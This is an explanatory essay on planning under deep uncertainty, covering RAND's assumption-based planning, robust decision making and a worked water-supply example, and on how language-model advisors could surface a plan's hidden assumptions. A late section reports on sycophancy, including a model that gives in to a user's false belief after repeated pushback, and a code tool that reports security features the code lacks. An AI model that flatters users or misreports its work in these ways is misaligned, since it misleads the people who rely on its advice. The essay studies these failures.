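# How AI advisors should surface load-bearing assumptions in decisions under deep uncertainty

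## What deep uncertainty is and how planners handle it

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a field of policy analysis that deals with choices whose results nobody can forecast with confidence, such as how high to build a sea wall, how large to make a reservoir or what shape an army should take in thirty years. Analysts look for the assumptions on which a plan rests, ask which of them could fail, and prepare for those failures. An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies a plan, whether or not anyone has stated it. It is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. Most of the methods are older than today's language models, the AI systems that read and write text. An AI advisor is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that helps people decide but does not decide for them. It could do a good part of the analysts' work, much of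 which is reading documents, asking questions and running calculations.

The usual definition of deep uncertainty comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of very long-term policy. Under this definition, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes how the main driving forces relate to one another, what probabilities to assign to the uncertain quantities in that model, or how to value the possible outcomes. A water utility may face all three problems at once. Its experts may disagree about how a warmer climate changes a river's flow. Even if they agreed, they might have no good basis for estimating the probability that the flow will fall by a tenth. Its customers may also disagree about how bad a summer of watering bans would be compared with higher bills or a valley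 flooded for a reservoir.

The words "cannot agree" matter because disagreement can create deep uncertainty even when each expert is sure. A town council faces it when two experts confidently give opposite forecasts. Better science won't always help, because measuring a river can't settle how to weigh a household's water bill against the value of a valley.

### Dice, fires and one-off judgments

A game of dice has none of these difficulties, because the players know the rules, can work out the odds and agree on what counts as winning. The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used a perfect die as an example of odds that anyone can calculate in advance. The chance of a six is one in six, and it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. Nobody can calculate from first principles whether a given building will burn, but a fire insurer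 can count the fires among many roughly similar buildings and turn the losses into a steady cost. Knight also mentions a champagne producer who loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting. The loss is therefore an expense like labor or materials, and it hardly matters whether the share is large or small.

Knight contrasted these cases with a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. There are too few similar cases to give a rate of success. The manufacturer will still form an estimate, judge how far to trust it, and act on both. But Knight thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that such a judgment is correct. He acknowledged that the difference between the cases is one of degree, since no two buildings are exactly alike and almost no decision is entirely without precedent.

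*Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), uses Knight's distinction to class car crashes as calculable risks, and long-term land use and global economic growth as unmeasurable uncertainties. It equates Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty with deep uncertainty. This is nearly right, but Knight's argument concerns probabilities, while the 2003 definition also covers disagreements about models and values, which can persist among people who agree on the probabilities.

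Long records can also mislead if the conditions that produced them change. Kalra and colleagues describe how forecasters in the 1970s projected American energy use to the year 2000 from a century of data in which it had risen in line with national output. Their load-bearing assumption was that the two would keep rising together. Nearly all the projections were much too high because the 1973 oil shock set off changes in technology, behavior and policy that broke the link.

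### Where the methods came from

RAND began working to improve the US Army's long-range planning in 1987, according to *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* (Dewar, Isaacson and Leed). The work centered on Army 21, an exercise in which the Army's Training and Doctrine Command tried to foresee how the Army should fight up to thirty years ahead. The planners had originally extended the trends of the day into a most likely future world and planned for it. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) considered this reasonable in a stable period such as the Cold War, but risky when no single future is very likely. They started instead from the assumptions behind present plans, which planners can know. The method drew a wider audience after the Soviet empire collapsed, because military organizations could no longer take even the next few years for granted.

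Another strand of work concerns computer models that nobody can properly check against real events. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), Hodges conceded that the central models of combat analysis were arguably almost entirely unvalidated and that most could never be adequately validated, but he thought analysts could still use them fruitfully. In 1993 Steven Bankes, also at RAND, named one such use exploratory modeling. The analyst treats each run as an experiment that shows how the world would behave if a particular set of guesses were correct, then runs the model again with other guesses. Planners can learn from a few thousand runs which guesses the result depends on, even though a single run may be worth little as a forecast.

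Out of the Army work came assumption-based planning, which has five steps:

1. Planners identify the plan's important assumptions, drawing on documents, interviews and observation.
2. They ask which of these are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers.
3. They define signposts, the events or thresholds that show an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail.
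4. They define shaping actions, which aim to keep an assumption from failing, or to make it fail where that is welcome.
5. They define hedging actions, which the organization takes now in order to be better prepared if an assumption fails.

Dewar and colleagues called an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar used the term "load-bearing assumptions". After the first two steps, planners can work on signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions in any order, because none of these depends on the others. The method is mainly for improving existing plans. It suits mature plans better than tentative ones, because the critical assumptions lie in trade-offs, few of which are visible until a plan has had to fit a budget.

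Robust decision making, which RAND researchers built partly on assumption-based planning and partly on exploratory modeling, adds the computer. It runs as a cycle:

1. Decision-makers set out their goals, their options and the things they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a model of a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each future being one combination of values for everything uncertain in the model.
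3. They look for the few conditions that best describe the futures in which the plan fails, a search known as scenario discovery.
4. Decision-makers weigh what it would cost to remove those failures, and the cycle starts again with an amended plan until they settle on one that is robust, meaning that it performs well across many futures by a stated measure.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency east of Los Angeles, went through this cycle starting in 2007. Its 2005 plan relied on more groundwater and far more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) report in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in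 about 120 of the futures. The analysts then kept the same near-term investments but added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand had grown too wide. This reduced the number of failures to about 30.

The number of futures in which a plan fails depends on the ranges the analysts chose to explore, so failing in 120 of 200 futures does not mean a plan has a 60 percent chance of failing. The improvement also depends on the agency carrying out its checks and acting on them.

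### Agreeing on assumptions or on decisions

Most traditional analysis settles its assumptions first and then works out which option is best. Kalra and colleagues show what can go wrong with the example of protecting New Orleans against hurricanes of category 5, the strongest class. The protection would cost about $20 billion. Its benefit B is the sum of the losses avoided, with later years counting for less:

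B = Σ pₙ × dₙ / (1 + δ)ⁿ, added up over every year n of the system's life

Here pₙ is the chance that such a hurricane hits the city in year n, about 1 in 500, and dₙ is the loss it would cause, currently about $25 billion. The discount rate is δ, and US regulations require analysts to try both 3 and 7 percent. The benefit is $6 billion at the lower rate and $1.3 billion at the higher, so on these figures the city should not build.

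Suppose, however, that climate change and sinking land make such floods five times as likely over the century, which was within the range of estimates at the time. The benefit at 3 percent rises to $23 billion, and building becomes worthwhile. If the analyst also counts the wider costs of a flood, the benefit reaches $46 billion. At 7 percent, the same two changes raise it to only $4.8 billion. A reasonable person could defend any of these figures. The parties to the decision know this, and they press for the assumptions that favor the option they already want. This can lead to deadlock, or to a decision that is best under the agreed assumptions and poor or disastrous under others.

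Analysts who agree may also share a doubtful assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law that committed the federal government to backing insurers after a very large terrorist attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack, which many people thought unrealistic, according to Lempert and colleagues. RAND's analysts varied that payment from nothing to full compensation, along with 16 other quantities, and found that renewal would save taxpayers money at almost any level of payment above zero.

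Analysts can instead begin with the options. They test each one under every party's assumptions and report the conditions in which it stops meeting its goals. The parties then look for a decision they can all accept, possibly for different reasons. They can still use the same measures, such as net present value, because only the order of the work changes.

Some disagreement remains. Once the parties know that a dike fails if the sea rises quickly and many people settle behind it, they still have to judge whether that combination is likely enough to justify a different choice, though this is a narrower question than the one they started with. They also need a model that all of them accept for testing options, even if nobody trusts its forecasts. Where good forecasts are available, the older order works well: Lempert and colleagues grant that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent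 basis for a choice when its assumptions hold. The right approach also depends on the stakes. A farmer with crop insurance or savings can sensibly plant the variety that yields most in normal weather, while one whom a few bad harvests would ruin has more reason to plant a lower-yielding variety that survives drought.

### What an AI advisor could take over

Lempert and colleagues divided the labor between people and computers long before language models. People recognize patterns, think of new options and know things that nobody has written down. They also often neglect inconvenient facts and lose track of long chains of cause and effect. The psychologist Gary Klein, whom Lempert and colleagues cite, found that people's mental simulations usually contain no more than three key variables and six transitions. A computer can follow a set of assumptions through many more steps and search for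 futures in which a favorite plan fails.

A language model can take on more of this work because it can also handle prose. In assumption-based planning, an AI advisor could read the plan, the minutes and the consultants' reports and draft a list of assumptions, including some that no document states. It could suggest events that might break each assumption, and propose signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for the planners to accept or reject. In robust decision making, it could help write the model, run it through thousands of futures, search for the conditions under which the plan fails, and explain the results to people who do not read code. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, its current introduction to the field, is more cautious and says only that the approach "may offer avenues for empowering uses of AI."

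The people affected still have to say what they value, supply local knowledge that no document contains, and make the choice. The reliability that the RAND researchers credited to computers comes from a program executing a stated model. A figure that a language model writes down without running such a program has no such guarantee, so an AI advisor should do its calculations in code that others can inspect.

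### A town choosing its water supply

A hypothetical town must choose a water supply to last until 2050. It now uses 100 units of water a year, and by 2050 demand will grow by a share g, to 100 × (1 + g). The river now yields 105 units a year, and its flow will change by a share c, which is negative if the flow falls. If demand grows by 10 percent, the town will need 110 units, so its current supply will be too small unless the river's flow rises enough.

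Plan A enlarges the reservoir, giving a yield of 126 × (1 + c). Plan B adds a desalination plant that supplies 30 units regardless of the river's flow, giving a yield of 105 × (1 + c) + 30. A plan fails if its yield is below demand.

The break-even point is the change in flow at which yield exactly equals demand. For Plan A at 10 percent growth, 126 × (1 + c) = 110, so 1 + c = 0.873, and the plan fails once flow falls by more than 12.7 percent. For Plan B, 105 × (1 + c) = 80, so 1 + c = 0.762, and the limit is a fall of 23.8 percent. Faster growth leaves less room in both cases:

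| Growth in demand by 2050 | Plan A fails if flow falls by more than | Plan B fails if flow falls by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.6% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 23.8% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 14.3% |

Plan B yields more than Plan A unless the river's flow rises by more than 42.9 percent. Any argument for the reservoir must therefore depend on something other than yield, such as its price or the energy that desalination uses. The townspeople may well disagree about how to value these.

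Suppose that growth is 10 percent and that one hydrologist expects the flow to fall by 5 percent and another by 10. Both plans work in either future, so the council doesn't need to settle the disagreement before choosing a plan, which could take a year. If a third hydrologist expects a fall of 18 percent, the disagreement matters, because only Plan B works in that future. The council then has to decide how seriously to take the possibility of a fall of more than 12.7 percent, and how much it would pay to protect against one.

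## Finding the assumptions a plan rests on

Assumption-based planning begins with a list of what the planners believe about the future. Few organizations keep such a list, and those that write some assumptions down leave others out, so someone has to read the plan closely and question the people who wrote it. Dewar and colleagues count almost any belief as an assumption, whether it is true, false or disputed. One of their examples is "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", a judgment stated as a fact, since analysts could only measure the number indirectly. Planners avoid a good deal of argument because they don't have to establish that an assumption is true before listing it. A town can list "the river will keep flowing as it does today" without first deciding whether it will.

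### Kinds of assumption

An explicit assumption is one that somebody has stated. It is directed if a higher authority imposed it and elected if the planners chose it themselves. Dewar and colleagues illustrate a directed assumption with planners whose superiors told them to assume that NATO would still exist in 15 years. Planners who decide for themselves to assume that no major nuclear exchange will occur are making an elected assumption.

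An implicit assumption is one that nobody has stated. It is unrecognized if the planners have not noticed it, and suppressed if they know about it and leave it out. Dewar and colleagues found both kinds in the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept, a 1990 draft of how the US Army would fight up to 15 years ahead. The planners had not noticed that they were counting on at least matching any enemy in long-range weapons. The suppressed assumption was that there would still be a separate Army, which is an awkward subject for an Army document.

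The kind of assumption affects what an AI advisor should do with it. Planners can revise an elected assumption themselves, but they have to take a directed one back to whoever imposed it. Dewar and colleagues took no position on whether suppressed assumptions should stay out of the plan, but thought planners should review them now and then, in private if necessary.

### Searching a plan by hand

The manual search goes roughly as follows:

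1. Collect the plan, the instructions its authors received, the studies that preceded it, and any speeches, articles or testimony about it.
2. Copy out every assumption that these documents state.
3. Mark each sentence in the plan that contains "will" or "must".
4. For each planned action, ask what would have to be true of the world for that action to be the right choice.
5. Interview the authors and agree on a list with them.

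The word "will" can introduce a forecast or an action. "Battlefields will be nonlinear" is a forecast, so the planner can add it directly to the list of assumptions. "We will stress offensive operations" describes an action, so the planner has to work out the belief that justifies it, perhaps that attacking would exploit some weakness in the enemy. "Must" usually marks a requirement with a reason behind it. For example, someone who says a brigade must be able to deploy within ten days probably believes that taking longer could mean losing in a crisis.

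The statements most useful for finding a plan's assumptions are those that reflect a choice. An army that stresses attack has given up some capacity for defense, presumably for a reason. Dewar and colleagues contrast this with a promise to produce soldiers of the highest quality. No army would set out to produce the worst soldiers, so the promise reveals little about the world the army expects, unless the army is choosing between a few excellent soldiers and many mediocre ones.

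Implicit assumptions are harder to establish because no single sentence proves them, so an analyst has to combine evidence from many passages. To show that the Army's concept assumed its long-range weapons would be effective, an analyst would note where the concept relied on those weapons and how it would be weaker without them. The analyst would also note that the documents contain no discussion of what to do if the weapons prove ineffective.

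A written plan is a better place to start than an organization's current operations, which often mix old plans with improvised adjustments. Recent events may already have broken some of the assumptions behind those operations, and Dewar and colleagues found it difficult to get people to think about the old assumptions once that had happened.

### The Army 21 search

RAND developed the method during Army 21, a long-range planning exercise. The Army's field manual was due for revision, so the researchers searched for assumptions in the draft concept that they expected to replace it. They used only documents dated September 1990 or earlier, because the concept kept changing afterward. From these they drew about two dozen assumptions, slightly over half of them explicit. Then, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, they interviewed members of the team that had written the concept. The two groups agreed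 on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit.

Dewar and colleagues published nine of the 23 assumptions as a sample. Looking back, they judged that only the implicit assumptions in the sample were arguably important, or load-bearing. The concept could often survive if an explicit assumption proved false. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent a great deal preparing to do so, but the concept would still work if the Army once had to fight alone. The concept would be in serious trouble, however, if the long-range weapons failed.

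This is one team's judgment of a small sample, but there is good reason to expect the same elsewhere. Writing an assumption down lets planners and their critics question it and prepare for its failure, which they can't do if nobody has noticed it. Dewar and colleagues thought the most dangerous assumptions were judgments that an organization had come to treat as facts, such as "The enemy cannot possibly approach by that route."

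### Having a language model read the plan

A language model can do most of this search in minutes, but it needs to be told to. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to write procedures for predicting risk, only 2.4 percent of answers from a first group of models and 21.1 percent from a group of frontier models named at least one key assumption behind the procedure.

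The most direct test of a model told to look for assumptions comes from software engineering. A software requirement is a sentence describing what a program must do, such as "Doctors can update patient records quickly." Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as

A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

Here W(R) is everything a competent software architect would need to assume to build what R describes, E(R) is the part stated in R, and the backslash means "without". For the doctors' records, the remainder might include how many milliseconds count as quick and how many doctors will be working at once.

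HiddenLens has six layers. The first uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out up to four words whose meaning seems unsettled, based on how evenly the model's attention is spread. The second passes the requirement and these words to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt includes three worked examples and instructions to act as an expert requirements analyst and reason step by step before answering. For each assumption, Llama must identify the ambiguous term, state the assumption, describe what could go wrong if it is false, and write a question that would settle the matter.

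A second BERT model then sorts the assumptions into six categories: performance, security, scalability, usability, reliability and rules specific to the field. In the fourth layer, the large model suggests three to five possible answers to each question. A human analyst picks one, edits it or writes another, and the last layer rewrites the requirement to match.

Singh and colleagues built a set of 312 requirements with 847 hidden assumptions and kept 15 percent for testing. Precision is the share of a method's proposed assumptions that match the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the method finds.

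| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of vague keywords | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain instructions | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| HiddenLens, plain instructions | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| HiddenLens, with three examples | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| HiddenLens, with examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement over the plain language model came from the prompt, and picking out the unsettled words first added only about three points. For planning, recall matters more than precision, because a planner can strike out a poor suggestion in seconds but can't prepare for an assumption that was never suggested. Even the best version missed more than a fifth of the assumptions on the reference list.

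These scores are probably less reliable than they look. Singh and colleagues describe the reference list as manually annotated, but they also describe building it with a program that sent each requirement to a language model and saved the assumptions the model returned. The scores may therefore partly measure how closely one language model's output matches another's. The program also skipped any requirement for which the model returned no assumptions, so the test can't show how often HiddenLens wrongly proposes assumptions for a requirement that is already complete. A proposed assumption counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with an entry on the list, which penalizes correct answers in different words and could reward wrong ones that share most of their words with the right answer.

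Plans pose a further problem for HiddenLens because it starts from individual words, and Singh and colleagues themselves point out that no linguistic signal marks a hidden assumption. The Army's concept assumed that there would still be a separate Army, but no vague word in it would have led a program to that assumption. For a plan, it makes more sense to start from the actions, as the manual search does.

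### Whole documents and the key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts review finished reports with a key assumptions check, in which they write down the beliefs behind a judgment and question each one. In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk to cybersecurity specialists, Roberts (2025) described a version that uses a language model. The program extracts the text of a report and prompts the model to list the key assumptions, without giving it any examples. Roberts tried it on a report about North Korean computer workers who get jobs at Western companies under false names.

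Many of the results read like the report's claims with "The document assumes that" in front of them. One was that North Korean workers use false identities and front companies to get into Western businesses, which is the report's subject. A real assumption would be something that claim depends on, such as that the records linking a worker to a front company are genuine. Roberts counted 30 assumptions of "varying quality" in the companion post, also titled *LLM SATs FTW*.

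The report was also too long for the model, GPT-4, to read at once, so Roberts split it into chunks, had the model search each one, and combined the lists. The model often missed evidence that was elsewhere in the report. This is a serious weakness, because a plan's demand forecast may be in one chapter and the building that depends on it in another. Newer models can read much longer documents at once, so chunks are usually unnecessary. Where they are unavoidable, an AI advisor should make a second pass, checking each action in the plan against all the other chunks for anything that supports or contradicts it.

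Giving a model more of the intelligence analysts' techniques does not reliably help. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models propose explanations for 988 incomplete cases, such as accidents and computer failures, with and without a library of 12 such techniques. Without the techniques, the ratings of the best and worst models were about 337 points apart. Adding them raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60. The study tested the library as a whole, so it does not show the effect of an assumptions check alone. In several of the records the researchers inspected, the model had worked out a range of possibilities and then dropped most of them from its final answer. An AI advisor should therefore save each candidate assumption as soon as it comes up.

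### Asking the authors

The RAND researchers didn't rely on documents alone, and an AI advisor also has to question the people who wrote the plan. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested the related skill of inferring a user's unstated goals. Assumptions are beliefs rather than goals, but to infer either, the model has to reason back from planned actions to the reasons for them.

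The tests were formal puzzles of five types, including stacking blocks, driving delivery trucks and operating planetary rovers. In each puzzle, a person gave a robot only some of their goals and held false beliefs about the starting situation. The model was given the robot's goals, the person's and the robot's views of the starting situation, and the plan the person expected the robot to follow. It had to name all the person's goals.

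None of the models asked a question without being told to, but the prompt was a direct request for an answer, which gave them little reason to ask. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75 percent of the unstated goals in the rover puzzles. But it found every unstated goal in a puzzle, without adding false ones, in only 56 percent of the rover puzzles and 15 percent of the satellite puzzles.

Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to ask questions, and had another language model answer in the person's place. Asking questions helped Gemma-4-26B identify exactly the unstated goals in 55 percent of the block puzzles, up from 18 percent. In the rover puzzles, Qwen's share fell slightly, from 56 to 52 percent. Both models also became more likely to add goals that the person did not have. Qwen's rate of doing so rose from 11 to 36 percent of its answers.

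The simulated person sometimes made the task easier by listing the goals outright, and sometimes made it harder by giving false information. The models were small and free for anyone to download, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better. Still, the extra goals are a good reason for an AI advisor to read its conclusions back to the planners after an interview and let them correct the list.

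### Policy and business plans

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test that scores language models on finding the assumptions in policy or business plans. *InterveneBench* (2026) covers a similar subject. It tests models on designing studies of policies such as tax reforms and naming the critical assumptions. But these are the assumptions behind a statistical method, for example that two groups would have followed the same trend without the reform, rather than the beliefs about the future on which the reform rests.

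*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the nearest working system, a program that breaks documents into claims, the evidence for them, and warrants. A warrant is the rule, often unstated, that makes a piece of evidence relevant to a claim. In one demonstration, a researcher reviews six papers on a redesigned cancer drug. Four report good results in mice, and one reports a failed trial in patients. The claim that the drug helps patients depends on the warrant that results in mice carry over to people. None of the papers states this warrant, so the program supplies it and marks it as inferred.

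Another demonstration uses five public assessments, including a RAND study, to examine whether the United States could close its gap in rare-earth magnet supply within five years. The assessments agreed that the supply was vulnerable and listed possible remedies, but neither point showed whether the gap would close in time. That depended on how fast the United States and its allies could expand processing and manufacturing.

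Vink and colleagues wrote these demonstrations themselves and collected feedback from four professionals. They did not measure how many assumptions the program found, missed or made up. Two of its features would still suit an AI advisor. The program marks its inferences so that users can tell them apart from what a document states, and it adds the model's proposals to the argument only after a person accepts them.

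### The town's reservoir plan

Suppose the town drafts this plan for the reservoir:

> The regional water authority has told us to plan for 10 percent growth in demand by 2050. We assume the river's flow will fall by no more than 10 percent. The town will enlarge its reservoir, which will then supply at least 113 units of water a year. The builders must finish by 2035, and customers will pay for the work through their bills.

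The AI advisor's instructions follow the manual search. It quotes every stated assumption, goes through each "will" and "must", asks what would have to be true for each action to be right, marks each result as quoted or inferred, and writes a question for the authors. With one interview, this yields six assumptions:

| Assumption | How the advisor finds it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Demand will grow by 10 percent by 2050 | Quoted, with the authority's instruction | Explicit, directed |
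| The river's flow will fall by no more than 10 percent | Quoted, as the town's own choice | Explicit, elected |
| The town will keep the right to take enough river water to fill the larger reservoir | Inferred from "will enlarge" | Implicit, unrecognized |
| The present supply will be enough until 2035 | Inferred from "must finish by 2035" | Implicit, unrecognized |
| Customers will buy enough water at the new price to cover the cost | Inferred from "will pay" | Implicit, unrecognized |
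| The farmers whose land the reservoir would flood will sell it | Interview with the town engineer | Implicit, suppressed |

The fourth assumption shows why working back from a date is useful. The town already uses 100 units a year, and the present supply is 105. If the river's flow fell by the full 10 percent before the builders finished, the supply would drop to 94.5 units. The plan could therefore fail before 2035 even if both of its explicit assumptions held.

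A town council might leave farmers' land out of its plan because it fears that mentioning the land would raise the price. An AI advisor reading only the plan could guess that the town needs more land, but not whether the council overlooked this or left it out on purpose. The advisor should label such assumptions "implicit" until the planners say which is the case.

### How the search fails

A careless search for assumptions produces truisms. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of an assumption is broad enough to include the laws of physics. A language model can list any number of items like "rain will continue to fall". To exclude this one, planners have to ask what plausible event could make it false by 2050. Asking whether the plan would change if it were false is not enough, because a town without rain would need another plan.

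However, an AI advisor shouldn't delete an item just because it sounds obvious. "The town will still run its own water supply in 2050" may seem as empty as the remark about rain until the county proposes to merge its utilities. The Army's belief that it would continue to exist was this kind of assumption.

Other items fill a gap in the argument but are uninformative. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) discusses an old objection to supplying missing premises, which is that one can always add a premise saying that if the stated reasons are true, so is the conclusion. In the town's case, this would be "if demand grows by 10 percent, the town should enlarge its reservoir." In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) have a language model propose missing premises, then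 translate them into formal logic to check whether the conclusion follows. A logical check like this won't catch the empty premise, because adding it makes the conclusion follow. The advisor has to name an assumption about the river, the customers or the law that could turn out to be false.

An advisor may also attribute to a plan an assumption that the people who wrote it do not hold. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three people judge whether each of 1,482 political tweets contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.516 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Plans are longer and more careful than tweets, but their readers will disagree too, which makes it hard to compile a reference list of assumptions for testing a model. This disagreement is also a reason to ask the plan's writers whether they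 hold an inferred assumption.

Suppressed assumptions are the easiest to miss, because people have deliberately kept them out of the documents the AI advisor reads. Minutes and early drafts sometimes reveal them. Otherwise somebody has to ask, and an official may be reluctant to answer if the reply will go into a shared record. The advisor can at least point out topics the plan oddly leaves out, such as land, staff or the organization's future, and leave the conversation to someone the official trusts.

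Nobody can know when a list of assumptions is complete. Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many are missing, using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one search finds 12 assumptions, another finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The searches have found 14 different assumptions, so about one is still missing. The method requires independent searches, but two runs of the same language model will tend to find the same obvious assumptions and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. It is better to compare the model's list with one a person wrote without seeing it.

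The list can also grow too long, because a language model can easily produce hundreds of candidate assumptions. Dewar and colleagues considered 2,000 clearly too many, but advised planners to err on the side of inclusion and, if possible, to cut nothing until they had checked which assumptions were vulnerable. They also thought planners should drop an important assumption only with the authority of the organization's leaders, so an AI advisor should not shorten the list without telling anyone. The remaining assumptions carry over to the next round of planning unless events have made them obsolete, and each new search may find assumptions that earlier ones missed.

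## Assumptions the AI advisor adds or accepts

An AI advisor that lists a plan's assumptions also makes assumptions of its own. To recommend a water supply, it has to decide whether "supply" means the yearly total or what the town can draw in August, how often a desalination plant breaks down, and whether to believe the council's figure for the river. Someone who checks only the plan will miss these assumptions, because the plan doesn't contain the advisor's answers.

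### Filling the gaps in a request

Computer programs are a good place to study the assumptions an AI adds, because anyone can inspect the finished program for decisions that nobody asked for. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a request for a system that checks users' credentials and returns a session token. A language model might write code that stores the passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The program would pass its tests, and the user would learn of the choice only by reading the code.

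Wu calls something an implicit assumption if the request does not state it, the program behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently. There were 676 such assumptions across 180 programming tasks, an average of 3.8 per task. Ordinary requests may lead to fewer assumptions, since Wu chose ambiguous ones and wrote 30 of them to omit at least two design choices.

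AssumptionMiner sends the request and the finished program to a language model. The model lists every design decision that the request did not require and names a realistic alternative to each. It also records a reason, a confidence score and a severity rating for each decision. The tool links each decision to the lines of code it governs, so a user can change one decision and have only those lines rewritten.

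Wu scored the lists by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best combination of freely available models scored 0.816 when an answer only had to name the right kind of decision, such as how to handle errors. The score fell to 0.66 when the answer had to identify the decision itself. GPT-4o did better on both measures, but it had written the reference list. Two developers reviewed that list for 30 of the tasks and kept 109 of its 111 entries. They did not look for missing entries, so the true recall could be lower.

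In a preliminary trial on those 30 tasks, Wu also had a model list the questions it would ask before writing any code. This scored 0.37, against 0.59 for examining the finished program, because the questions concerned what might matter rather than what the model had decided. An AI advisor should therefore draft its recommendation first and then search the draft for assumptions. It should also quote the passage that depends on each assumption, because AssumptionMiner sometimes reported security features that the code did not contain, such as tokens that expire after an hour.

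### From programs to policy advice

Language models fill gaps in other work too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts received the same data and hypothesis, and each chose its own variables and statistical model. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives an example closer to planning. In the Delphi method, experts answer questions in rounds and see an anonymous summary of the others' answers before revising their own. Lorenz and Fritz had language models play the experts and repeated several human studies, including one on ransomware.

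The briefing for that study gave a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 when one does. One question was about the payment size when a victim pays, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz discovered this by reading the experts' written reasons. After they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median.

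Policy advice differs from code in two ways that make the advisor's job harder. First, an assumption in a program shows up in what the program does, whereas a recommendation to build a reservoir can depend on a belief about farmers that appears nowhere in the text. Second, a programmer can settle most assumptions by choosing, as when she replaces MD5 with a stronger method. The council can choose to plan for August, but it can only forecast the river's flow. The advisor should list choices and forecasts separately, or a council member may tick "confirmed" beside a forecast and think that settles it.

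Corrections can also have side effects. When AssumptionMiner rewrote only the lines linked to a changed assumption, 83 percent of the programs were still valid code, compared with 100 percent for methods that reworked the whole program. Most failures occurred because other parts of the program depended on the old assumption. After a correction, an advisor should rerun the whole analysis, not just edit the affected paragraph.

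### Accepting a doubtful premise

A council member might ask, "Since the river will fall by no more than 10 percent, how large should the reservoir be?" An advisor could do the arithmetic correctly and never mention that the answer depends on the 10 percent limit. Accepting a false premise is one form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user believes or wants to hear.

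*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a test in which a user keeps defending a false belief. An answer counts as sycophantic if it endorses or substantially validates the belief. In one conversation, the user believes that swimming right after a meal causes dangerous cramps. The model corrects this, maintains the correction through three rounds of pushback, and gives in on the fifth turn. A test with a single question can miss this failure, though one conversation can't show how often it happens. Planning discussions last much longer than five turns, and officials often have reasons to keep repeating a favorite assumption.

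A friendly manner does not make an AI advisor reliable. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title states that training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

Results on false beliefs transfer only partly to deep uncertainty. An advisor should correct a user's false belief about swimming because the facts are known. Nobody knows the river's flow in 2050, so an advisor that corrected the council would replace one guess with another. It should instead answer the question on the council's premise, say what evidence supports that premise, and give the point at which the answer changes. For the reservoir, that point is a 12.7 percent fall in flow, only 2.7 percentage points more than the council assumes.

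The advisor should still change its mind when it has a reason to, but not just because the town engineer repeats her forecast for the fourth time. If she explains that somebody moved the river gauge in 1998, the advisor has a reason to reconsider, because the old flow records may mean something different.

### Simulated experts who think alike

An advisor can also narrow a decision by considering too few futures. One apparent remedy is to have a language model play a panel of experts. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) describes such a panel on Germany's energy transition up to 2050. A single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts in fields such as policy, technology and public behavior. The simulated experts agreed on 15 factors, including the role of hydrogen and the strictness of climate policy, and gave each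 factor three possible states. They then scored how far each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another.

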